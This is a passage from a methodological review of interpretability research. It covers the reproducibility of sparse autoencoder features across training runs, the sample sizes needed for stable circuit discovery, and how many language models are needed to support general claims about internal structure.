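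Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Position*. Matched features in their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M had an average similarity of 0.80, but about 17% of the matched pairs had a similarity below 0.58, so a substantial minority of features may have no real counterpart. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, which favours a high score.

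### Reappearance probability

Comparing two training runs shows only whether a feature from one reappeared in the other. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimate each feature's probability of reappearing, which they count as a new run containing a feature with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each on a billion tokens, and compared the features of one SAE with those of the other 95. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. They found that 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable, and that the average probability of reappearing was about 0.75.

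Few groups can train 96 SAEs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three for most of their settings, so each feature has two comparison runs. They label it stable if it matches in both and unstable if it matches in neither. A feature with a reappearance probability of 0.7 gets the label "stable" 0.7² = 49% of the time, "unstable" 9% of the time, and no label the other 42%. With 95 comparison runs, the standard error of the estimate is

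√(0.7 × 0.3/95) ≈ 0.047,

so the estimate is typically within about 0.05 of the truth, and a 95% interval extends about 0.09 either way.

The table shows how often a feature would match in every comparison run, and the lowest reappearance probability that matching in every run would not rule out at the 5% level.

| Comparison runs | Perfect record if the probability is 0.7 | Perfect record if it is 0.9 | Lowest plausible probability after a perfect record |
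|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 81% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 24% | 66% | 0.47 |
| 10 | 3% | 35% | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 12% | 0.86 |
| 95 | Almost never | Almost never | 0.97 |

The share of an SAE's features that count as stable therefore depends on the number of comparison runs. If the average reappearance probability is 0.75, between 56% and 75% of features would count as stable with two comparison runs, because the average of *p*² must lie between 0.75² and 0.75. Under the stricter rule with 95 runs, 52% of the same features counted as stable.

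All three groups that measured overlap between seeds with this threshold fed every run the same text in the same order, so they measured only the effect of the starting weights. Giving each run different text would probably reduce the overlap. The 96 SAEs all come from a single trained GPT-2, so they count as one observation for a claim about language models in general.

### What more training tokens change

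Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training budget from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share of features fell quickly at first, then levelled off near 8%. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly. In this setting, more training tokens made some intermediate features stable but did not eliminate the unstable ones.

The 8% applies only to that setting. Across three models, three layers of each and three dictionary sizes, the unstable share ranged from 0.5% to 47%. It also depends on the type of SAE, as these results for the same GPT-2 layer show:

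| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work at several values of *k*, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. ReLU is by far the most stable but reconstructs the hidden states less accurately. JumpReLU comes close to TopK's accuracy with about a third as many unstable features.

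Allowing more active features per token makes TopK SAEs less stable. On Pythia-70M, after a billion training tokens, Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features were stable at *k* = 64, 56% at *k* = 128 and 3% at *k* = 256. At *k* = 256, 69% of features never fired, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

Other details of training may matter as much. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, also trained TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, with a dictionary twice as large. Fewer than 10% of their features had a decoder match at 0.7, compared with the 64% and 56% that Lim and colleagues found for the same layer. So the share of stable features reflects the training recipe at least as much as the language model. Adding a small penalty on the SAE's weights raised the share of live features that met Paulo and Belrose's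 strict criterion from under 2% to about 35%. But at *k* = 40 the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 features alive, so the number of shared features rose much less, from at most 330 to roughly 600.

An SAE can need far more training tokens to learn stable features than to reconstruct hidden states well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, the SAE trained on 5 million tokens already reconstructed hidden states almost as well as the one trained on 500 million. But with a TopK variant, only 2% of features met the strict matching criterion at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.

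Those percentages may even be too high for independent runs. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched features have the same index number in both SAEs. With thousands of features, this would be very unlikely unless the two SAEs started from the same random weights. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on smaller and larger datasets will eventually agree, but the proof assumes that training finds the best dictionary and that only one dictionary is best (identifiability), and collecting more tokens doesn't guarantee either assumption.

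### What the unstable features are

Unstable features contribute little on average. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features and measured how much worse the SAE reconstructed the hidden states, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token from the reconstruction. Unstable features are active less than half as often as stable ones, so the team removed four times as many of them, and the effect was still much smaller than that of removing stable features. This is good evidence about ordinary text, but a feature that matters only in a rare situation would barely change an average over such text.

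Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. The word "substring" appears in 39% of explanations of unstable features and 11% of explanations of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32%, respectively. Using only the explanations, GPT-5 classified 100 test features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

The unstable features of different training runs span much the same space, even though individual features rarely reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions along which one run's unstable features vary, and these directions described the unstable features of other runs almost as well as those runs' own directions did. Different runs may therefore represent the same space with different sets of features.

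Gerasimov and colleagues used a simulation to show how this could happen. They built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions describe a plane about equally well. In GPT-2, though, the unstable features spread over the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, far more than the two of a plane. The team acknowledges that the simulation shows one possible mechanism and doesn't prove that it produces every unstable feature.

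Researchers can pool features from several runs, remove near-duplicates and build a new SAE from the features that reappear most often. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, SAEs built this way from a modest number of runs reconstructed hidden states about as well as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable features.

### A control with a random model

An SAE will also find features in an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, explanations of the resulting features scored about as well as explanations of features from trained models.

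Gerasimov and colleagues repeated this control with GPT-2 and also measured whether features recurred across runs. Explanations of the random model's features could still score highly, but most of those features did not recur over a wide range of matching thresholds. SAEs on the trained GPT-2 kept a large group of features that did. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned, and recurrence across runs is a useful second test. Recurrence doesn't show that the model uses the feature, though, and testing that requires an intervention.

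### Predicting stability from one run

Lim and colleagues tried to use a single SAE to predict which features are stable across runs. They calculated six statistics for each feature, including how often it is active and how much removing it worsens the reconstruction. A logistic regression on all six distinguished stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.869 at *k* = 64, compared with 0.610 for activation frequency alone. The test left out features that matched in only one of the two comparison runs, which made the task easier.

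Crowding, the average similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE, was the best single predictor of whether a feature recurred (AUROC 0.816). More crowded features recurred more often. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because an SAE should have more freedom to choose different directions in a crowded region, as in the simulated plane.

They consider two explanations. Crowded regions may contain important concepts that every run represents with many features, while isolated features may arise by chance from the starting weights. Alternatively, a crowded region may contain so many directions that one of them passes the 0.7 threshold even if it is a different feature.

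The activations of stable features and their matches had a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. Under the second explanation, matched features should often be active on different tokens, and false matches should be most common in the most crowded regions, but agreement was highest there. This is strong evidence that the matches are real. It supports the first explanation only indirectly, because nobody has shown that the concepts in crowded regions are more important to the model.

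The predictor trained on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models as predictors trained directly on them, with AUROCs within 0.012. On GPT-2, its AUROC was 0.414, worse than guessing, because one of the statistics varies 142 times as much there as in Pythia-70M and dominated the prediction. Rescaling the statistics to GPT-2's own averages and spreads raised the AUROC to 0.772, compared with 0.823 for a predictor trained on GPT-2. A predictor fitted to SAEs trained on 50 million tokens scored only 0.697 on SAEs trained on a billion. Researchers working with a new model family or a different training budget should therefore train at least a few extra SAEs to check the predictions.

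### Token counts for rare features

Rare features need far more text just to be measured. Lim and colleagues calculated their statistics on 1.31 million tokens. A feature active on one token in 100,000 would fire about 13 times in that sample. Even if those firings were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.7 per 100,000. They probably aren't, because a feature for an unusual topic may fire several times in one document and in no other, which reduces the effective sample size. The study excluded features with fewer than 100 firings, and researchers would need 10 million tokens to expect 100 from this feature.

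Using too few tokens can also inflate the count of "dead" features. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens, and 65% of the features in their largest SAE met that definition. A feature that fires once per 10 million tokens on average would have a 37% chance of being counted as dead.

It takes even more text to learn a rare feature consistently. Song and colleagues trained their SAEs on 500 million tokens and grouped features by how often they fire. Multiplying a feature's firing rate by the number of training tokens gives roughly how many examples an SAE had to learn it from.

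| Firings per million tokens | Approximate firings during training | Features | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 50–1,200 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 1,200–27,000 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 27,000–600,000 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 600,000–13 million | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,000 | 13–296 million | 33 | 0.96 |

A feature active on one token in 100,000 fires about 5,000 times, which puts it in the second row. Moving it to the third row would take about 2.7 billion tokens if the number of firings were all that mattered.

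The size of the dictionary probably matters too. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that, under certain assumptions, an SAE recovers the most common features first and adds rarer ones as its dictionary grows. Under those assumptions, the SAE is certain to recover a feature once its frequency exceeds a constant multiple of the combined frequency of all the features too rare to fit in the dictionary.

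They tested this on two embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. The matches across SAE sizes seem to conflict with Paulo and Belrose, who found less overlap in larger SAEs. Both findings can be true if common features persist and the features added in larger SAEs are rarer and differ from run to run, because the shared fraction can fall even as the number of shared features rises.

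### An SAE for the ten-generation study

The ten-generation study has far too little data to train its own SAE. With 4,096-dimensional hidden states and 16,384 features, an SAE has about 134 million weights, but the study has only 5,000 tokens. The smallest token budget Ghosh and colleagues tried was a thousand times larger.

The researchers could instead use an existing SAE trained on general text, if there is one for their model and layer. At *k* = 64, an average feature would then fire about 20 times in the 5,000 tokens, but a feature that fires on one token in 100,000 would have only a 5% chance of appearing. Any comparison between the four "cognitive states" would still be based on ten generations.

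Researchers who find a feature that seems to mark self-checking should look for a counterpart in SAEs trained from other seeds before naming it. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the feature's probability of reappearing in a new run is only 0.05 after a match in one other run, but 0.74 after matches in ten out of ten.

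## How many inputs a circuit needs

A sparse autoencoder can describe what a hidden state contains, but not which parts of the model produced it. To find those parts, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that produces a particular behaviour. They usually measure the effect of each connection on many inputs, average the effects, and keep the connections with the largest averages. If they use too few inputs, the connections they keep depend on which inputs they happened to sample.

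### Patching a connection

Researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Each connection carries the output of one node to a later one. GPT-2 small, the usual test model, has 156 nodes and 32,491 connections.

Activation patching measures what one connection does on one input. Take the prompt "The book on the table", after which the model should favour a singular verb. The researcher also writes a corrupted version, "The books on the table", which calls for a plural verb, and then runs the model three times:

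1. on the clean prompt, saving every component's output;
2. on the corrupted prompt, saving the same outputs;
3. on the clean prompt again, but with the corrupted value sent along one connection.

The connection's effect is the model's answer in the third run minus its answer in the first. If the probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the effect is −0.15.

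Testing each connection in GPT-2 small separately takes about 65 million runs for 1,000 inputs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates the effects of all connections at once for each input. It multiplies the change in each connection's value by the gradient, which is how fast the answer responds to a small change in that value. This estimate is inaccurate when the answer doesn't change linearly with the value, so a refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs.

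The researcher then averages each connection's effects over all inputs and keeps the top-scoring connections as the circuit. To test it, they corrupt every connection outside the circuit and check whether the model still gives the same answer.

### From averages to a ranking

Suppose a connection's effects have mean μ and standard deviation σ across inputs. The average over *n* independent inputs has a standard error of σ/√*n*. Dividing by the mean gives the relative error:

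(σ/|μ|)/√*n* = CV/√*n*,

where CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation as a share of the mean. With a CV of 0.5, 100 inputs give a relative error of 5%. With a CV of 1, the same precision takes 400.

An error of 5% can easily put two connections in the wrong order. If their true effects are 1.00 and 0.95, both have a CV of 0.5 and they vary independently, the weaker one will appear stronger in 23% of samples of 100 inputs. Getting the order right 95% of the time takes about 515 inputs, or 2,060 if the CV is 1. Both effects are measured on the same inputs, so they may tend to rise and fall together, in which case fewer inputs are enough. But among thousands of connections, many have nearly equal effects, and the cutoff for the circuit will probably fall among some of these.

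The usual measure of agreement between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits with 100 connections each have 72 in common, the index is 72/(100 + 100 − 72) = 0.56. The index also falls when circuits differ in size. If a circuit of 100 connections lies entirely inside a circuit of 200, the index is 0.5. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), circuits from different seeds had a median index of 0.53 on one task, although the larger circuit typically contained 93% of the smaller one.

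We can estimate how errors in the scores affect this index. A connection whose true score is *t* standard errors above the cutoff enters the circuit with probability Φ(*t*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It enters the circuit from one sample but not the circuit from a second sample with probability Φ(*t*)(1 − Φ(*t*)). If scores are evenly spread around the cutoff, the expected number of connections in the first circuit but not the second is 1/√π, or 0.56, times the number of connections per standard error. The table applies this to a circuit of 100 connections, with ten connections for every 5% difference in score near the cutoff.

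| Inputs per sample | Relative error, CV 0.5 | Expected Jaccard index | Relative error, CV 1 | Expected Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 0.70 | 32% | 0.47 |
| 100 | 5% | 0.89 | 10% | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | 0.97 | 3.2% | 0.93 |

The index depends on the assumed spacing. With 30 connections per 5% instead of ten, 100 inputs and a CV of 0.5 would give an index of 0.71.

Selection makes the chosen connections look stronger than they are, as it does with the best layer for a probe. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that estimates from a fixed sample can mislead researchers who scan many candidates, so they should test the finished circuit on new inputs.

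### How much circuits change between samples

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this instability for GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on three tasks. One was verb agreement. In another, the model has to name the person who receives something in a short story about two people. In the third, it has to complete a phrase like "The war lasted from the year 1352 to the year 13" with a later year.

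Exact patching was feasible only for GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its mean (a CV of about 0.5). With the EAP approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. EAP is so much noisier that it needs at least four times as many inputs to match the precision of exact patching.

They used the bootstrap to see how this affects circuits. They randomly resampled the dataset's inputs with replacement 100 times and repeated the whole search on each new dataset. The average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.56, compared with 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts.

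The average of 0.56 covers eight combinations of model and task. One of them, verb agreement in GPT-2 small, has a perfect score of 1.00, but its circuit is a single connection. Without it, the average is 0.50. However, many of the unstable circuits were also poor matches for the full model. On the naming task, the circuits for Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs, so their instability is weak evidence of how stable a good circuit would be.

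On the newly generated datasets, the same model's circuits for the same task disagreed with the model on only 15% of inputs. Resampling alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the results on new and resampled data, so the datasets probably differed in other ways. The gap is therefore not enough to conclude that circuits tolerate new data better than resampling.

Changing the method sometimes changed the circuit almost completely. For the instruction-tuned Llama on the naming task, one way of approximating the effects gave a circuit that shared only one connection with the median circuit (Jaccard index 0.07). The two circuits had nine and six connections. But the search did rule out most of GPT-2 small. When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once and collected 330 circuits for the year task, only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections ever appeared, and seven appeared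 in more than 80% of the circuits.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples, but they stress that the field has not agreed on a threshold. The index is coarse for small circuits. If a circuit has fewer than nine connections, replacing one of them lowers the index below 0.8. The index also weights every connection equally, so a circuit with a stable core could score low because its minor connections keep changing. Most of their results come from EAP and its variants, though they argue that any method that averages varying effects and then applies a cutoff has the same problem.

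Some papers report more stable results. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes EAP and its variants as producing "highly stable circuits across data resamples". However, the software ranks whole components or neurons, and choosing among 156 components is easier than choosing among 32,491 connections. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) scores individual parameters and keeps the top 10,000. The selection from ten examples shared 90–97% of its parameters with the selection from 100. If the ten were among the 100, some of that agreement is automatic. Comparing selections from two separate sets of 100 examples would be a better test.

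### Better scores and different templates

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) try to separate the variation that better methods can remove from the variation that comes from the model. They propose a method called CEAP. Like EAP-IG, it moves the input from corrupted to clean in small steps and records the gradient at each one. EAP-IG weights every step equally, while CEAP weights each step by how much the connection's value changed during it.

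A comparison of CEAP with EAP-IG used four samples of 1,000 inputs from a dataset of about 10,000. Each method found a circuit for each sample, and overlap was measured across the six possible pairs of circuits. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. Both methods' circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, so CEAP's stability did not come from choosing irrelevant connections. With only four circuits per setting, the estimates of overlap are rough, but the improvement appears in many settings.

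Rephrasing still had an effect when Wu and colleagues used a better method, which found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 inputs. Circuits for prompts with the same template were usually similar, but those for different templates could be almost entirely different. For example, the prompts "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent" both test verb agreement, but their circuits had an index of only 0.13. Using the first prompt's circuit on the second pushed the model towards the wrong form of the verb. This is a single pair chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

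The result seems to conflict with the index of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases, probably because they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual prompts. A circuit found from a mixture of templates depends on the proportion of each template. For a claim about verb agreement in general, the template is therefore closer to the independent unit than the prompt is, as it was for Qiu's maths problems.

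Wu and colleagues consider a third kind of variation "largely benign": the same circuit can seem to work well on one input and terribly on another. This concerns the score for the finished circuit, not the varying effects of single connections. The score is

|1 − (circuit's effect)/(model's effect)|,

where each effect is the change in the answer between the corrupted and clean inputs. If the model's effect is 0.50 and the circuit's is 0.45, the score is 0.1. If they are 0.01 and 0.06, the score is 5, although the circuit is off by 0.05 in both cases. Wu and colleagues found that extremely bad scores usually came from inputs on which the model's own effect was close to zero.

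They recommend adding up the effects over all inputs before dividing. In this example, however, the two errors would cancel and the circuit would seem perfect. Also reporting the average size of the gap would reveal the errors.

### Different connections, same mechanism

Two circuits can share few connections and still do the same job. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this on a copying task, where the model sees a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and should continue with D. Four versions of the task each used words from a different frequency range in the training data, and a fifth mixed the ranges. For each version and each of five Pythia models, they searched for a circuit three times, using a fresh set of 1,050 inputs each time, which gave 75 circuits.

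The circuits came from ACDC, a method that starts with the whole graph and goes through the connections one by one, removing those that barely affect the output. Even with 1,050 inputs, the connections it kept still varied. Circuits from the same version had an average Jaccard index of 0.79 in the smallest model but only 0.39 in the largest. The average was 0.01 to 0.03 lower for circuits from different versions.

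But the circuits also worked on one another's inputs. A circuit found on one set of inputs was almost exactly as accurate on another set of the same version. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency range raised accuracy on the other versions by 81–97% as much as on their own. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five versions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Apparently, several sets of connections could perform the same function, and each search found one of them.

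A test that could never detect different mechanisms would also give this result. The team therefore trained small models on a task in which the first token selected one of two rules, either copying a token from the prompt or recalling a memorized pairing. In six of these models, they first disabled components directly to confirm that the two rules relied on different ones. Their usual analysis then found the difference. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other, and the Jaccard index was 0.21 between rules, compared with 0.79 between repeated searches for the same rule. This makes the main result much more convincing, although two mechanisms in a large pretrained model could be harder to separate than two that researchers trained into a small one.

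A smaller replication with verb agreement also found high transfer (94–99%). Both tasks varied only word frequency, so these results do not contradict Wu and colleagues' finding that changing the template can change the circuit.

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches on fresh inputs, or at least five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the connections that appear in most of the searches. Their searches took about ten GPU-hours per circuit. They also recommend testing the circuit with only the selected connections intact. Many studies instead leave all the outgoing connections of a selected component intact, which raised the accuracy of one shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points.

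The required number of inputs depends on the claim. If researchers claim that particular connections matter, those connections have to reappear in circuits found from new samples. If they claim only that two sets of inputs use the same mechanism, the circuits found from each set can differ, but each circuit has to work on the other set.

### When the analysis changes and the model does not

More inputs do not help if the result depends on how researchers analyse them. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested this with GPT-2 small and the naming task by varying seven analysis choices, such as how to score connections and how to corrupt the prompt. All the options already existed in published software. The pre-registered plan had 18,480 combinations. One scoring option crashed, leaving 15,840, of which 7,561 produced a circuit under the study's rules.

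A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers mainly produce the behaviour and how widely it is spread. The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen combinations give different claims. If *N* combinations produce claims and *n*_c of them give claim *c*, it is

*F* = 1 − Σ *n*_c(*n*_c − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1)).

For example, if ten analyses split five, three and two between three claims, 14 of the 45 pairs agree and 31 disagree, so the flip rate is 31/45, or 0.69. In the study it was 0.73. The most common claim, that the behaviour is widespread and mainly in the early layers, came from 41% of the circuits. The second most common, that it is in a few components in the late layers, came from 28%.

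Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. About a third of the circuits had ten connections and more than a quarter had 10,000, and nearly 80% of pairs compared circuits of different sizes. Among circuits of the same size, the flip rate was 0.27 overall. It was zero for circuits with 5,000 or more connections, which all led to the same claim, and about 0.45 for smaller circuits. So the headline figure exaggerates the disagreement, but a good deal remains after accounting for size.

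Fixing the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, lowered the flip rate by less than 0.001, while fixing the measure of circuit quality lowered it by 0.14. In this study, the choice of prompts mattered far less than the choice of analysis, so a larger sample would have done little to settle the claim. Readers can't see this variation when a researcher tries several settings and publishes only one.

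Mahale also argues that the circuits do not share a mechanism, because they succeed on different inputs. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.015. But the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, and circuits that are close to guessing will be right on different inputs. The largest were right about 95% of the time, and their few errors fell mostly on different inputs. Those errors are better evidence that the circuits are not fully interchangeable, but they do not overturn the transfer results of Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose circuits in the larger models all kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy.

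### Circuits for long generations

The tasks in these studies have short prompts and a next token that researchers can score as right or wrong, but a 500-token generation has no such token. Once a patched model produces a different word, the rest of the text can diverge, and the saved values no longer correspond to the same positions. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) extends attribution patching to answers of several tokens, but free text is much longer and has many acceptable continuations.

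Researchers could use rollouts to measure how a patch affects the rest of a text, but the estimates are noisy and take a lot of compute. With 100 rollouts with the patch and 100 without, the standard error for one input can reach seven percentage points, and the effect of a single connection is probably smaller. Testing every connection in GPT-2 small, with 100 rollouts of 500 tokens per connection, would take 1.6 billion tokens for each input.

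Researchers therefore cannot use the published overlaps and CVs to choose a sample size for long generations. Méloux and colleagues say only that instability may take a different form there. The formula for relative error and the advice to repeat the search on fresh inputs still apply, but researchers need a pilot study to estimate the CV for their own task.

In the ten-generation study, the researchers could look for the circuit behind one decision, such as whether the model starts to check its work at the end of a given sentence. Ten prompts would give a relative error of 16% with a CV of 0.5 and 32% with a CV of 1. With a CV of 1, reducing the relative error to 5% would require 400 prompts, and three searches on separate sets of prompts would require 1,200. If the three circuits share few connections, the researchers can still test whether each one works on the other two sets.

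## How many models support a general claim

The ten-generation study used only one model. With enough prompts and generations, its researchers could be almost certain that this model moves through four "cognitive states" and still have little idea whether any other model does. How many more models they need depends on which models the claim covers and how closely the available models are related to each other.

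### One set of weights, one recipe, or language models in general

The narrowest claim is about the weights that one training run produced. A broader claim is that the same training recipe (architecture, data and settings) would give four states again with another seed. The broadest claim is about language models in general.

Thousands of generations from one model only make claims about that model more precise. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) makes this point about psychological studies of language models. Repeated answers from one model may be independent draws, but they share the same parameters and training history, so they cannot replace answers from different participants.

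As with prompts, more generations reduce the sampling error within each model but leave the variation between models unchanged. If the effect has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between models, the average effect across four models has a standard error of at least 5 points. With four values, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96, which would typically be about 16 points. With one model, researchers cannot estimate the variation between models.

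The same limit applies to experiments on training. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, Wang and Ma (2026) trained a small GPT-2 once on ordinary English and once on each of two altered versions. They caution that one run per condition rules out formal statistical inference. With reversed sentences, the model's final loss (its prediction error) was up to 2.25 times as high as with English, a difference unlikely to come from the random seed alone. The other alteration made learning harder on one dataset but had little effect on the second, and only repeated runs could show how much of that difference was noise.

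### What four, six or eight models can show

The sign test described earlier for correlations also works for models. If all *n* models change in the same direction, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)^*n*. This is 0.125 for four models, so Harrasse and colleagues could not have reached the 5% level with their four pairs, however clear each result was. For six models, it is 0.03.

A general claim usually implies more than a consistent direction. It implies that exceptions are rare. The limit on exceptions works like the limit for a behaviour that never appears in a sample of generations. If none of *n* randomly chosen models is an exception, the share of exceptions in the population could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

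*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Models, all showing the pattern | Two-sided sign test | Exceptions could be up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 78% |
| 4 | 0.125 | 53% |
| 6 | 0.03 | 39% |
| 8 | 0.008 | 31% |
| 20 | below 0.0001 | 14% |

A pattern found in six out of six models is statistically significant on a sign test, even though nearly two fifths of all models could be exceptions. Getting this one-sided 95% upper limit below 10% takes 29 models that all show the pattern, and getting it below 5% takes 59. A single exception among eight models raises the limit from 31% to 47% and gives a sign test p-value of 0.07. If the pattern holds in 90% of models, six chosen at random will all show it only 53% of the time.

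The table treats each model's own result as certain. Neuroscientists with few participants face a similar problem. *Bayesian inference of population prevalence* (Ince, Paton and colleagues, 2021) proposes testing each participant separately, then using the proportion of positive results to estimate how common the effect is. *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* notes that the method also works for deep neural networks.

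Counting models requires a known false-alarm rate. If the test on each model has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the upper limit on the share of exceptions after four positives out of four rises only from 53% to 55%. But if an analysis reports discrete states in half of the models that have none, four such models would all test positive 6% of the time, so four out of four would not even rule out that every model is an exception. Researchers should therefore run the recovery test described earlier before counting models.

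### Why the available models are not a random sample

These calculations assume that researchers draw models independently and at random from the population the claim covers. In practice they use models whose weights they can download and that fit their hardware. Trott notes that nobody has worked out what a representative sample of language models would look like, and that companies and research groups mostly build models for their own purposes.

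Many of those models also have a common ancestor. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, show how much this can affect internal structure. They studied induction heads, which help a model predict "c" after "b" if "a b c" has already appeared. Three small models that started from the same random weights, but differed in data order, tokenizer and word embeddings, had no induction heads in the same positions. When the three instead started from a network already trained on English, with new tokenizers and embeddings, the average overlap (Jaccard index) was 0.83, and the shared heads were exactly those of the original network.

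Three models with the same base therefore count as roughly one observation for a claim about where induction heads are. Eight fine-tuned models from two bases could count as only two, which would raise the upper limit on exceptions from 31% to 78%. Three of the four pairs that Harrasse and colleagues studied belong to the Qwen family. Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs, can create similar ties between models with different architectures.

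Separately trained models may resemble each other because they learned from much the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Agreement was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Some of the overall agreement probably comes from questions with one tempting wrong answer, which would mislead unrelated models too.

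*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for all three models, so a surprising event pushes all the errors in the same direction even if the models have nothing in common. The correlations therefore overstate the dependence between the models. Both studies also measured answers, and models can give the same answer for different internal reasons.

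Shared training data may give every model in the sample the same bias, which is a problem if the claim is about any language model, including future ones trained on quite different data. It is not a problem if the claim is only about models trained on today's web text, because that data is part of the definition of the population.

Linguists face a similar problem, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. One remedy is to give each language family its own baseline in the statistical model. According to *Computational Typology* (2025), this ignores the structure within families and assumes that languages are equally closely related in every family, so researchers increasingly model the whole family tree. Part of the family tree of language models is public, since developers often state which base model they started from. A simple version of the linguists' remedy is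 to average the results within each family and then count families instead of models.

### What counts as the same structure

Researchers have to define agreement before they can count how many models agree. Trott proposes five axes along which a structure in one model could correspond to a structure in another. The last column shows how they apply to the ten-generation study.

| Axis | What the models share | For the four "cognitive states" |
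|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job | The states occur during the same kinds of reasoning |
| Positional | The same layer, or the same relative depth | The states are clearest halfway through both networks |
| Developmental | The same timing during training | The states appear after a similar number of training tokens |
| Relational | The same connections to other components | The states follow one another in the same order |
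| Configurational | The same geometry of weights or hidden states | The clusters have a similar arrangement in space |

Trott treats functional correspondence as the minimum and the other axes as additional evidence. A finding can generalize along one axis but not another. For example, heads that attend to the preceding token appeared at a consistent time in training, but their location varied. Their development over training correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same model size and at 0.95 between different sizes. Any two curves that start near zero, rise and level off will correlate strongly, so the similar timing of the initial rise is better evidence. Larger models tended to develop these heads slightly earlier.

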